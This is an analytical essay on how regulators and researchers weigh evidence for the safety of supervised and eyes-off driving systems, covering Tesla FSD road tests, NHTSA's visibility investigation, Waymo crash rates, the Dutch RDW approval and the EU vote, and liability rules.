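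The car often read the sign correctly at first. The display briefly showed 30, then changed to 50, and the car followed the second number. A Citroën C3 with an ordinary sign-recognition system read every sign correctly on the same routes, according to Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België*. So the signs were legible, although the comparison doesn't show how well a Citroën would drive itself.

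The Tesla drove too fast in 21 places over 400 km, or one per 19 km. The group chose those streets to test low speed limits, so this rate would not apply to ordinary driving, still less to a motorway. The test shows that the error is common in such streets, but 400 km is too short to show that any error is rare. Even if the car had made no errors over that distance, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that it makes no more than one per 130 km. Johanna.be also reported that the car behaved cautiously around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way.

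A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which approved the system in Belgium, replied that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible", according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). That answer could work for a supervised car, but not for an eyes-off car, because its driver may not know the speed limit.

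*We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) reports the longest of these tests, a series of daily drives in a Tesla Model Y in Queensland, Australia. The researchers recorded more than 500 events in which they had to intervene or the system revealed an important limitation. They intervened at least once on every trip. In one case the car ahead stopped near a railway crossing, and Zheng had to brake hard to keep the Tesla from stopping on the tracks.

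| Test | Distance | Conditions | Result | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAA, three hands-on cars | 1,641 km | Congested motorways | 370 interventions | One per 4.4 km |
| AAA, two hands-off cars | 1,108 km | Congested motorways | 81 interventions | One per 13.7 km |
| Johanna.be, Tesla Model 3 | About 400 km | Belgian roads, dry | Too fast in 21 of 41 chosen places | None that applies to ordinary driving |
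| Zheng, Tesla Model Y | Not stated | Queensland roads, more than 100 days | More than 500 events | About five a day |

Zheng's total would be more useful with a distance, but some of the individual events are still informative. The car wove almost every time it approached a certain small bridge. The researchers had to intervene more than 90% of the time with time-restricted speed limits, such as those near schools. Zheng says most events involved everyday situations like these. An average doesn't show how unevenly drivers meet such errors, since somebody who commutes over that bridge meets one every day while other drivers may never see it. A supervising driver soon learns to watch out at the bridge, but a driver who is reading won't notice reaching it.

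### Tesla's system in glare, fog and dust

An eyes-off system has to detect when low sun or fog degrades its camera images and alert the driver early to take over. The US regulator NHTSA has been investigating how well Tesla's supervised system detects such conditions and warns the driver.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Full Self-Driving on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. It wanted to know whether the system could detect such conditions and respond appropriately, and whether there had been other similar crashes. In the document that ended the evaluation, the agency counted nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. The person killed was a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

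In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall. It covers about 3.2 million cars. The analysis is meant to assess whether the system can "detect degradation and alert the driver with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026). The agency is also examining Tesla's changes to the software that is supposed to do this.

In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed by then, the system did not detect the reduced visibility or did not alert the driver until just before the impact, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. In several, the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Tesla said a software update would have affected about a third of the nine crashes, but NHTSA was not convinced that updates had fixed the problem and said failures had occurred both before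 and after them.

The warning may also have become weaker. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, Tesla changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its sound in 2024, and NHTSA has asked about the change. If so, Tesla removed one of the features that make drivers respond faster in takeover experiments.

Nine crashes alone do not establish a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far its cars have driven into low sun, or how often the system detected the glare and the driver took over without incident. Those cases don't produce crash reports, so an investigation that starts from crashes will include mostly failures. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data may have led to underreporting, and NHTSA was looking at six more crashes that might be related, according to FOX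 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. An engineering analysis can also end without NHTSA finding a defect.

Still, the crashes are directly relevant to whether a driver could look away. To give ten seconds' notice at 100 km/h, a system must warn the driver about 280 metres before the hazard. A system that detects its own perception failure just before impact gives almost no notice.

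They also expose a weakness in the calculation at the start, which uses the same figure in all conditions for the share of errors the driver catches. Low sun dazzles the driver as well as the camera. If it makes errors more frequent and also makes drivers miss more of them, supervision fails most often in the conditions where it is most needed. Drivers who catch 99% of errors over all driving could catch a far smaller share at sunset.

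### Waymo without a driver

Waymo's Level 4 taxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so their record doesn't have this problem. They had driven 170.7 million miles (275 million km) this way by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million miles in February 2026, according to Jang's (2026) paper on pricing insurance for such cars, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*.

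Most comparisons with human drivers cover only part of that distance. Jang summarises two. Kusano and colleagues compared crash rates over 7.1 million miles, correcting for road type and unreported crashes. Di Lillo and colleagues counted third-party insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found nine for property damage and two for bodily injury. They compared these with claims against all drivers in the same areas, and separately with claims against drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids.

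| Outcome | Compared with | Waymo's rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police-reported crashes | Human drivers | 55% lower | |
| Crashes with a reported injury | Human drivers | 80% lower | |
| Property damage claims | All drivers | 88% lower | 77% to 95% lower |
| Property damage claims | Drivers of recent cars | 86% lower | 73% to 94% lower |
| Bodily injury claims | All drivers | 92% lower | 71% to 99% lower |
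| Bodily injury claims | Drivers of recent cars | 90% lower | 64% to 99% lower |

The intervals in the table come from applying the Poisson distribution to the numbers of claims, treating the human rates as exactly known. The bodily injury intervals are wide because there were only two claims, but even their lower ends are large reductions.

The choice of human benchmark could still make Waymo look better than it is, because these studies compare it with average drivers, not the careful and competent drivers described in the British and UN rules. If, for illustration, careful drivers cause half as many property damage claims as average drivers, Waymo's rate would be 76% lower than theirs, with an interval of 54% to 89%. Only a much stricter benchmark would remove the advantage.

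Counting the same events for Waymo and for human drivers matters at least as much. Jang also uses the crash reports that companies have to send to NHTSA, and finds 648 Waymo crashes in about 116 million miles. That is one crash per 290,000 km, compared with one claim per 3.7 million km in the insurance study. The rates differ by a factor of 13, mainly because the federal reports include minor crashes and crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo would look dangerous if its federal count were compared with human insurance claims, and nearly perfect if its insurance claims were compared with all human crashes, including minor ones.

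The record provides less evidence about deaths. At the 2013 US rate, human drivers would kill about two people in 200 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no more deadly than human drivers, so 200 million miles would be too few even if nobody had died.

Lin and colleagues raise the question of independence because Waymo was involved in the analysis that compared it with human drivers. They do not think this invalidates the result, but they ask for open methods and, where feasible, independent replication. Full independence is difficult because relating crashes to distance driven requires mileage data, which Waymo has but public crash databases don't contain. Even Jang, who took the crashes from a public database, had to estimate the distances from Waymo's own disclosures.

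Jang's main concern is how well the record generalizes. More than 90% of the miles in the analysis come from three metropolitan areas, and the miles in each area are spread over many software versions. Jang treats every release as a sudden change in risk, so Waymo's mid-2023 software does not carry the same risk as its mid-2024 software. Software developed mostly on Phoenix streets might do worse in San Francisco's denser street grid.

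Jang estimates a city's crash rate by combining the city's own record with the average of all the cities. In the four cities studied, the city's own record has a weight of 0.12 to 0.46, so more than half of each estimate comes from the average. A low weight need not mean that the data are poor, because the weight is also low when cities differ little. A city that Waymo has not yet entered has no record of its own. Jang proposes giving more weight to cities with similar roads and traffic, but calculates that it would take about twelve cities to detect whether this improves the predictions. With only four, even an insurer who trusts the existing record can't say with much confidence how well it predicts the crash rate in a fifth.

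That difficulty arises even with the same company and the same kind of car. Waymo's record contains no evidence about another maker's sensors, software or tests. An operator also decides where Waymo's taxis drive, while the owner of a private car can use its system wherever it will switch on. Few, if any, of Waymo's miles were driven in conditions like those on a European motorway at 130 km/h.

One automated system has driven a long distance in ordinary traffic without supervision, in areas its maker chose, and crashed less often than people do. A car maker can cite this record as evidence that such driving is possible, but it has to show separately that its own car can do it.

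### Eyes-off cars in private hands

The record of private cars with eyes-off systems would matter most to a driver who wants to read while the car drives, but it must be short because there have been so few of these cars. Land Line reported that Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the only Level 3 system available to American buyers in the spring of 2026, and only on certain roads in California and Nevada.

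Such a record grows slowly, even with invented figures that are generous. If 1,000 owners each drove 5,000 km a year with their eyes off the road, they would cover 5 million km a year. A year without a dangerous error would support a claim of fewer than one such error per 1.7 million km. The earlier example, in which one death per billion kilometres was acceptable, required 60 million km without an error. These owners would need 12 years to drive that far, and the maker could not change the software during that time.

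Neither of the longer records can replace one from eyes-off cars in ordinary use. Drivers of supervised cars correct errors that would go uncorrected in an eyes-off car, and Waymo's taxis never ask a passenger to take the wheel. Only the eyes-off record can show how often owners who have been reading for half an hour fail to answer a takeover request, and what happens in the seconds after the others respond. To measure this, the maker would have to record every request, the driver's response and the distance driven with the system active, as well as any crashes.

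## How approval authorities have weighed the evidence

An approval authority has to decide, before a system has a long road record, whether its maker may sell it. In Europe this decision is called type approval. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the system that drove too fast in the Belgian road test. Drivers using it may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road.

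The approval therefore does not address whether a driver may look away. But RDW used most of the kinds of evidence described above, published some of its figures and then had to defend them to other governments. Authorities have approved only a few eyes-off systems, mostly for slow traffic, and the public knows less about the evidence for those approvals.

### An exemption in return for equivalent safety

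Tesla's system does not meet all the requirements of UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance. A national authority can still approve it under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation if Tesla meets three conditions, listed in *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), a set of slides from RDW. Tesla must explain why its new technology is incompatible with the rules, describe the measures that ensure "at least an equivalent level of safety" to the requirements it wants to be excused from, and supply test results that prove this.

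The benchmark is a driver assistance system that follows the rules, with a driver watching. Tesla did not have to show how its system would perform without that supervision.

End-to-end driving is a new technology in which one large machine-learning model turns camera images directly into steering and braking. Gouweleeuw and Mostert write that such a model may not meet Regulation 171 because engineers sometimes can't hold it to specific limits and authorities can't easily repeat a test and get the same result. Inspecting the design is also less informative. In conventional software, an inspector can look for the part that handles a no-overtaking sign. An end-to-end model may have no such part, so the authority has to rely more on tests and statistics.

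Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard of safety data, lists five exemptions that the company requested, with evidence for each.

| Tesla wanted the system to be allowed to | Some of the evidence Tesla offered |
| --- | --- |
| Start manoeuvres itself on motorways, without asking for hands on the wheel, if a camera can monitor the driver | 99% fewer minor collisions during motorway lane changes than in manually driven Teslas |
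| Do the same on other roads | 95% fewer minor collisions during lane changes on these roads |
| Start manoeuvres even when the driver seems inattentive | An attention warning came shortly before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America |
| Corner harder than the rules allow | 55% to 75% fewer hard-cornering events than in manually driven Teslas |
| Exceed the detected speed limit to suit the traffic | In 98% of high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic |

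Not all of these requests result from machine learning. A maker can program any car to prompt the driver to put their hands on the wheel, whatever kind of software steers it.

The request about inattentive drivers is the most relevant to whether a driver may stop watching the road. Of 513 million lane changes, 2.5% began within seven seconds of an attention warning, which Tesla takes as a sign that drivers were paying attention. But that is still almost 13 million lane changes. If the system makes a dangerous error in one of them, the driver is less likely to catch it.

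### What RDW examined before April

In RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June after a debate in the Dutch parliament, the authority says it assessed the system for more than 18 months. It spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather, and completed more than 1,000 test runs. It also compared data from 1.8 million km driven with the system in Europe against data from recent Teslas without it. RDW checked how Tesla had collected its data and had its own experts review Tesla's statistical analysis.

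The authority investigated seriously and did not simply accept the maker's word, but none of these numbers is large enough to show that serious failures are rare. Even if the car had passed all 1,000 test runs, and the runs had been a random sample of real driving, the failure rate could still be as high as one run in 333 under the zero-failure rule.

The 1.8 million km can show, at best, that the system has fewer than one collision per 600,000 km. According to Tesla's dashboard, manually driven Teslas with modern safety aids had 2,229 major collisions in about 12.6 billion km in Europe in 2025, or one per 5.7 million km. (Tesla's major collisions appear to be roughly those that set off an airbag.) If the system had crashed as often as those drivers, it would have had a 73% chance of completing 1.8 million km without a major collision. To show by collisions alone that the system did no worse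 than those drivers, Tesla would have had to drive about 17 million km in Europe without a major collision.

Tesla therefore also relied on events that are more common than crashes, such as automatic emergency braking. In its European tests, emergency braking activated 4.7 times per million km on motorways, compared with 70 times for manually driven Teslas. On small local streets, the rates were 424 with the system and 406 with manual driving, so the system had no advantage there, although the 424 figure is based on only 37 events.

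The motorway difference is large, but trained test drivers supervised the system, while ordinary customers drove the other cars. Emergency braking is also a poor measure of missed objects. If the driving software and the emergency braking system both fail to detect a pale trailer, the brakes don't activate and the missed object isn't counted.

For its collision analysis, Tesla used data from North America, where customers drove about 1.9 billion miles with the system in the first ten months of 2025. On motorways there, cars using it had 45% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with the same safety aids. But European motorways are safer. Tesla found that the system's collision rate on North American motorways was almost identical to the rate for manual driving on European ones, at one major collision per 13.7 million km. The 95% interval for the difference runs from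 17% fewer collisions with the system to 21% more.

Tesla acknowledges that these comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers may switch the system on when driving is easy and take over when it gets hard. RDW also says that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. It was explaining how European approval differs from American practice, but the point also weakens the case for using American collision rates in Europe.

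### What 24 million kilometres add

In June, after the approval, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". By the zero-failure rule, this supports a claim of fewer than one relevant incident per 8 million km, at 95% confidence.

RDW's explanation does not define "relevant". If every major collision counts, the result is encouraging. At the European rate for manually driven Teslas, the fleet would have had about four major collisions in that distance, and the chance of having none would have been only 1.4%. If owners used the system only on motorways, where such collisions are rarer, that chance would have been 17%.

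If RDW counts only crashes that the system caused, the comparison with manual driving is invalid, because the figures for manual driving include crashes that were someone else's fault. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, reports that Dutch drivers have filmed the system crossing solid lane lines (ETSC, 2026). Unless RDW disputes that footage, its definition of a relevant incident must exclude some breaches of traffic rules.

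The average distance is only 600 km per car, or ten hours of use at 60 km/h, which is too short for most owners to become complacent. A fleet of 1,200 cars that each drove 20,000 km would cover the same total distance and provide much more evidence of how drivers behave after months without an error.

Drivers were also supervising throughout, as the approval requires. If they caught 99% of dangerous errors, the record is just compatible with a system that made one such error every 80,000 km, and so one uncorrected error every 8 million km. Without supervision, 40,000 owners each driving such a system 10,000 km a year would together experience 5,000 uncorrected errors a year.

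RDW responds that it judged an assistance system, which includes the driver. Sensors monitor whether the driver is watching the road and has their hands free to take the wheel. The car warns an inattentive driver and eventually locks the system for a time. RDW says that reading a newspaper is neither permitted nor possible. Tesla takes the same position in its dashboard, calling it a "fundamental mischaracterization" to judge the system only by how well it carries out manoeuvres.

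For an approval under Article 39, this is a fair answer, since the rules it replaces also assume a supervising driver. But it makes the case for safety depend on how well the monitoring works. RDW has also become more cautious in its safety claims. In April it said strict monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it said "at least as safe", which is the standard Article 39 requires and is easier to support.

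### Objections over undisclosed evidence

Six days after the approval, ETSC sent RDW nine questions. *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asks RDW to publish the evidence for its statement that correct use of the system contributes positively to road safety. It cites American insurance research that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that emergency braking and similar aids already prevent.

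ETSC also asked how much hands-off driving slows drivers' reactions, whether the monitoring detects a phone in the driver's hand, and how RDW had assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use. It asked whether RDW had tested the system at night and whether RDW knew about the American investigation into glare and fog.

In June, ETSC urged national ministers not to recognise the Dutch approval until someone other than Tesla had answered such questions in public. RDW replied in its explanation that it can't always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval. That is a reasonable reason to withhold software or camera specifications, but it's harder to see why a definition of "relevant incident" or the number of interventions per 1,000 km must stay secret.

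Tesla's dashboard is public and fairly detailed, and includes some results unfavourable to the company. But Tesla chose the measures and comparisons. ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* also cites a Reuters investigation in May that raised new questions about Tesla's safety claims. The investigation was based partly on interviews with nine data labellers and a former self-driving engineer.

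ETSC also complains that the national experts who decide on EU-wide approval meet behind closed doors, and that Europe has no counterpart to the NTSB that could investigate a crash and publish what the car's data showed. Without the NTSB's reconstruction, the public would know far less about why the car at Mountain View steered into the barrier.

### A system designed to exceed the speed limit

The Swedish objection concerned an intended feature, Tesla's Speed Offset setting, which lets the driver choose by how much the car may exceed the posted limit, originally by up to 50%. The Swedish Transport Administration wrote that the EU should not approve the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* reports from regulators' emails that an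 investigator at the separate Swedish Transport Agency was "quite surprised" to learn that Tesla allowed speeding.

A count of failures would not include this speeding, because the system was working as designed. The old setting allowed 75 km/h where the limit was 50 km/h, which more than doubles the braking distance.

Tesla did not respond to requests for comment on the Swedish letter, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). Its manual tells drivers not to rely solely on the system for speed limits. Denmark's road authority and an Estonian official similarly said that the driver remains responsible for the speed when their countries recognised the Dutch approval, according to Just Auto. Holding the driver responsible settles who pays a speeding fine, but it does not reduce the harm to a pedestrian hit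 at 75 km/h.

Other officials judged the driving itself, and their views differed. A Finnish official asked whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. A Danish official thought the system had coped very well with rush-hour traffic in Copenhagen, according to Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa*. Both could be right, because driving in Copenhagen's rush hour doesn't test how the system handles ice. Finland has since recognised the approval.

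Tesla changed the system under pressure from Germany, France and others. In *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, Afonso (2026) reports that RDW approved a cut in the maximum speed offset from 50% to 10% in November. According to Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the setting now returns to zero each time the driver starts the car, attention warnings come earlier, and drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h. Tesla also renamed the system in Europe from Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving.

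The lower offset does not solve the problem found in Belgium, where the car read a 30 km/h sign and then switched to a limit of 50. With a 10% offset, a car using that wrong limit may drive at 55 km/h past a school. Tesla could change the offset in one update because it was a design decision, but it would need new tests to show that misread signs have become rare.

### The European vote

RDW's approval applied only in the Netherlands at first, but other EU countries could recognise it. Twelve countries, including the Netherlands, had approved the system by late November 2026. EU-wide approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. The responsible committee discussed this in June and October without voting, and its agenda for 15 December lists a possible vote.

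France, long a critic, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026). It has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads. In October, Germany's transport minister had backed a fast approval, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026).

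If those two countries and the twelve that have approved the system all vote yes, Tesla will have the support of 14 countries with roughly 62% of the EU's population, and will need at least one more. The twelve aren't all certain to vote yes, since Estonia was still undecided about its vote when it recognised the approval. If the committee rejects the Dutch request, the national approvals lapse after six months.

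The vote will decide where Tesla may sell the system. It adds no evidence about how often the software makes mistakes. Most of the changes that won support concerned speed settings, driver monitoring and the system's name.

### Eyes-off systems in slow traffic

Authorities approved the first eyes-off cars for a much easier task. Japan's transport ministry approved Honda's traffic jam system in November 2020, and Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot a year later under UN Regulation 157. Nevada and California allowed Drive Pilot in 2023. China's industry ministry issued its first two permits for Level 3 cars in December 2025, to Changan and Arcfox, a brand of the carmaker BAIC.

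The last column gives the braking distance from the highest permitted speed at 6 metres per second squared, without any reaction time.

| System | Main operating conditions | Top speed | Braking distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honda, Japan | Congested expressways | 50 km/h | 16 m |
| Changan, China | Congestion on named roads in Chongqing | 50 km/h | 16 m |
| Mercedes-Benz, Germany, at launch | Motorways in dense traffic, daylight, good weather | 60 km/h | 23 m |
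| Mercedes-Benz, California and Nevada | Selected highways in dense traffic, daylight | 64 km/h | 26 m |
| Arcfox, China | Named expressways in Beijing | 80 km/h | 41 m |
| Mercedes-Benz, Germany, later version | Motorways, right-hand lane, behind another vehicle | 95 km/h | 58 m |
| Maximum under UN Regulation 157 | Motorways | 130 km/h | 109 m |

When Honda launched its car in 2021, it said it had simulated about ten million traffic situations and driven test cars about 1.3 million km on Japanese expressways. Even if the test cars made no dangerous errors, that distance would support only a claim of fewer than one such error per 430,000 km, so the case for approval must have relied heavily on simulation and design.

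Mercedes-Benz mostly described its hardware. Drive Pilot has a laser scanner and radar as well as cameras, a sensor for water on the road, and duplicate steering and braking systems so that one failure doesn't leave the car without control. These features deal well with several of the faults discussed under design analysis. But neither Mercedes-Benz nor the KBA appears to have published an error rate, and none seems to have been published for the two Chinese cars either.

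Customers' cars added little evidence, because Honda leased out only 100. If each had driven 1,000 km a year in suitable traffic jams, a year without an error would have supported a claim of fewer than one error per 33,000 km.

### Easier to prove and harder to sell

A maker that wants to prove an eyes-off claim has good reasons to choose motorway traffic jams. Braking distances are short, there are no pedestrians or crossings, and a vehicle ahead has usually just driven through the same stretch of lane without trouble. Excluding rain and darkness removes more triggering conditions, and engineers can test the remaining cut-ins and sudden stops at closely spaced speeds and gaps. If the driver never responds to a takeover request, the car can stop among vehicles that are hardly moving.

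Crashes at low speed also kill fewer people, which allows a higher error rate. The earlier example accepted one death per billion kilometres and assumed that one in 50 crashes was fatal, so the maker had to drive 60 million km without an error. If only one in 1,000 crashes in slow traffic is fatal, the same calculation requires 3 million km. At an average of 30 km/h this still takes 100,000 hours, compared with 600,000 hours for the faster system at 100 km/h. (An authority might object that the cars could then cause twenty times as many minor crashes.)

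The maker also has to show that the system will not switch on outside its operating conditions and that it detects early enough when those conditions are about to end.

The same restrictions made the systems hard to sell. In Germany, buyers paid several thousand euros for a feature that worked only in daytime traffic jams in good weather, while a hands-off system cost much less and worked at full motorway speed. Mercedes-Benz raised Drive Pilot's speed limit to 95 km/h but left the system out of its revised S-Class in early 2026. BMW had offered a system that worked at up to 60 km/h, including in the dark, but left it out of the revised 7 Series.

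As far as is publicly known, the reasons were commercial, and no authority withdrew either approval because of crashes. That doesn't show the systems were safe, because the fleets were small and rarely used. Weak demand gives makers a strong incentive to offer hands-off systems, which require less evidence, on more roads.

### Who pays after a crash

Under RDW's approval, the driver of the Tesla remains responsible throughout. The law has to be different for an eyes-off car, since a driver can't reasonably be blamed for not watching a road they were allowed to ignore. But this doesn't mean the manufacturer automatically pays instead.

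| Where | Who pays first when the eyes-off system causes a crash | What happens then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | The person who operates the car, usually the owner, through insurance | The insurer can try to recover the money from the maker |
| Germany | The car's registered keeper, through compulsory insurance and regardless of fault | The insurer can pursue the maker for a defect; the driver is liable for ignoring a takeover request |
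| California and Nevada | Depends on state law and the facts of the crash | Mercedes-Benz has said it accepts responsibility for crashes that Drive Pilot causes when used as intended |
| China, under the pilot rules | The insurer, then the company that operates the car | That company can claim against the maker or the software developer |

In Japan and Germany, the victim therefore gets compensation without having to prove that the software was defective. The dispute over the software comes later, between companies that can afford experts and may have access to the car's data.

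Drivers of eyes-off cars keep some duties everywhere. German law allows them to turn away from traffic, but they must stay alert enough to take over when the car signals them to or when obvious circumstances require it. A court may have to decide whether a strange noise or a line of flashing hazard lights was obvious to a driver reading a message. The first permits in China avoided part of this problem because companies linked to the carmakers operated the cars, and ordinary buyers could not yet use the function.

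A maker's willingness to accept liability is some evidence that its system is reliable, since the company knows its own test results and would lose money if they were bad. Some people treat it as proof, but the amount at stake may be small. If 1,000 cars each drive 5,000 km a year in traffic jams and cause one crash per million km, the maker pays for five low-speed crashes a year. A large company could easily afford this even if the system were still too unreliable for 100,000 cars on a fast motorway.

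### Before release and after it

Authorities also differ in how much they examine in advance. European authorities examine a system before it is allowed on the road. In the United States, makers certify their own cars and NHTSA checks them once they are on the road, although California and some other states require permits for automated driving systems.

| | Before release | After release |
| --- | --- | --- |
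| RDW, Tesla's hands-off system | Audit of the company, review of the safety concept and the simulator, track and road tests, maker's data | Monthly reports from Tesla; review of software updates |
| UN Regulation 157, eyes-off lane keeping | Prescribed tests and an audit of the safety argument | Maker monitors its cars and remains responsible for their safety |
| NHTSA, United States | No federal approval | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
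| China's Level 3 pilot | Tests, then a permit for one model on named roads | Supervision of the makers and the companies that operate the cars |

RDW normally receives such reports once a year and has raised the frequency to monthly for Tesla. Monthly reporting matters because the approved software keeps changing, and a bad update to 40,000 cars could cause a lot of harm in a year. Each car averages 600 km in about ten weeks, so together they drive around 10 million km a month. A single monthly report can therefore reveal a type of incident that happens once per million km, but not one that happens once per 100 million km.

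The monthly reports would be most useful if they included the interventions that prevented crashes, as well as the crashes themselves.

Gouweleeuw and Mostert say that exemptions such as Tesla's need their own monitoring and that RDW assesses how software updates affect them. They also describe Article 39 as a temporary path, because an approval starts a discussion about changing the rules to fit the new technology. Evidence from one company's exemption can therefore influence what every maker has to prove later.

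In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a UN regulation on automated driving systems that covers eyes-off and driverless cars. It is unlikely to take effect before early 2027, because member countries first have several months to object. Under the regulation, a maker must present a safety case for the particular system and show that its own safety management is competent throughout development and use. The authority audits both and checks the claims with tests on tracks and public roads. After release, the maker must monitor its cars and report safety problems.

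This resembles what RDW did with Tesla, but the claim is much harder to prove. RDW could accept errors that an attentive driver would correct. Under the new regulation, the system has to match a competent and careful driver by itself, except when it hands over to a driver who has had time to respond. To show that a system meets that standard with 24 million supervised kilometres, a maker would also have to disclose how often the drivers had to correct the car.

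The regulation does not appear to set a maximum error rate or a minimum test distance. The maker proposes its own figures, and the authority must judge whether the evidence supports them. An authority that accepts a claim of "no relevant incidents" without a definition of "relevant" would learn little from the safety case, even if the maker had followed every step of the procedure.
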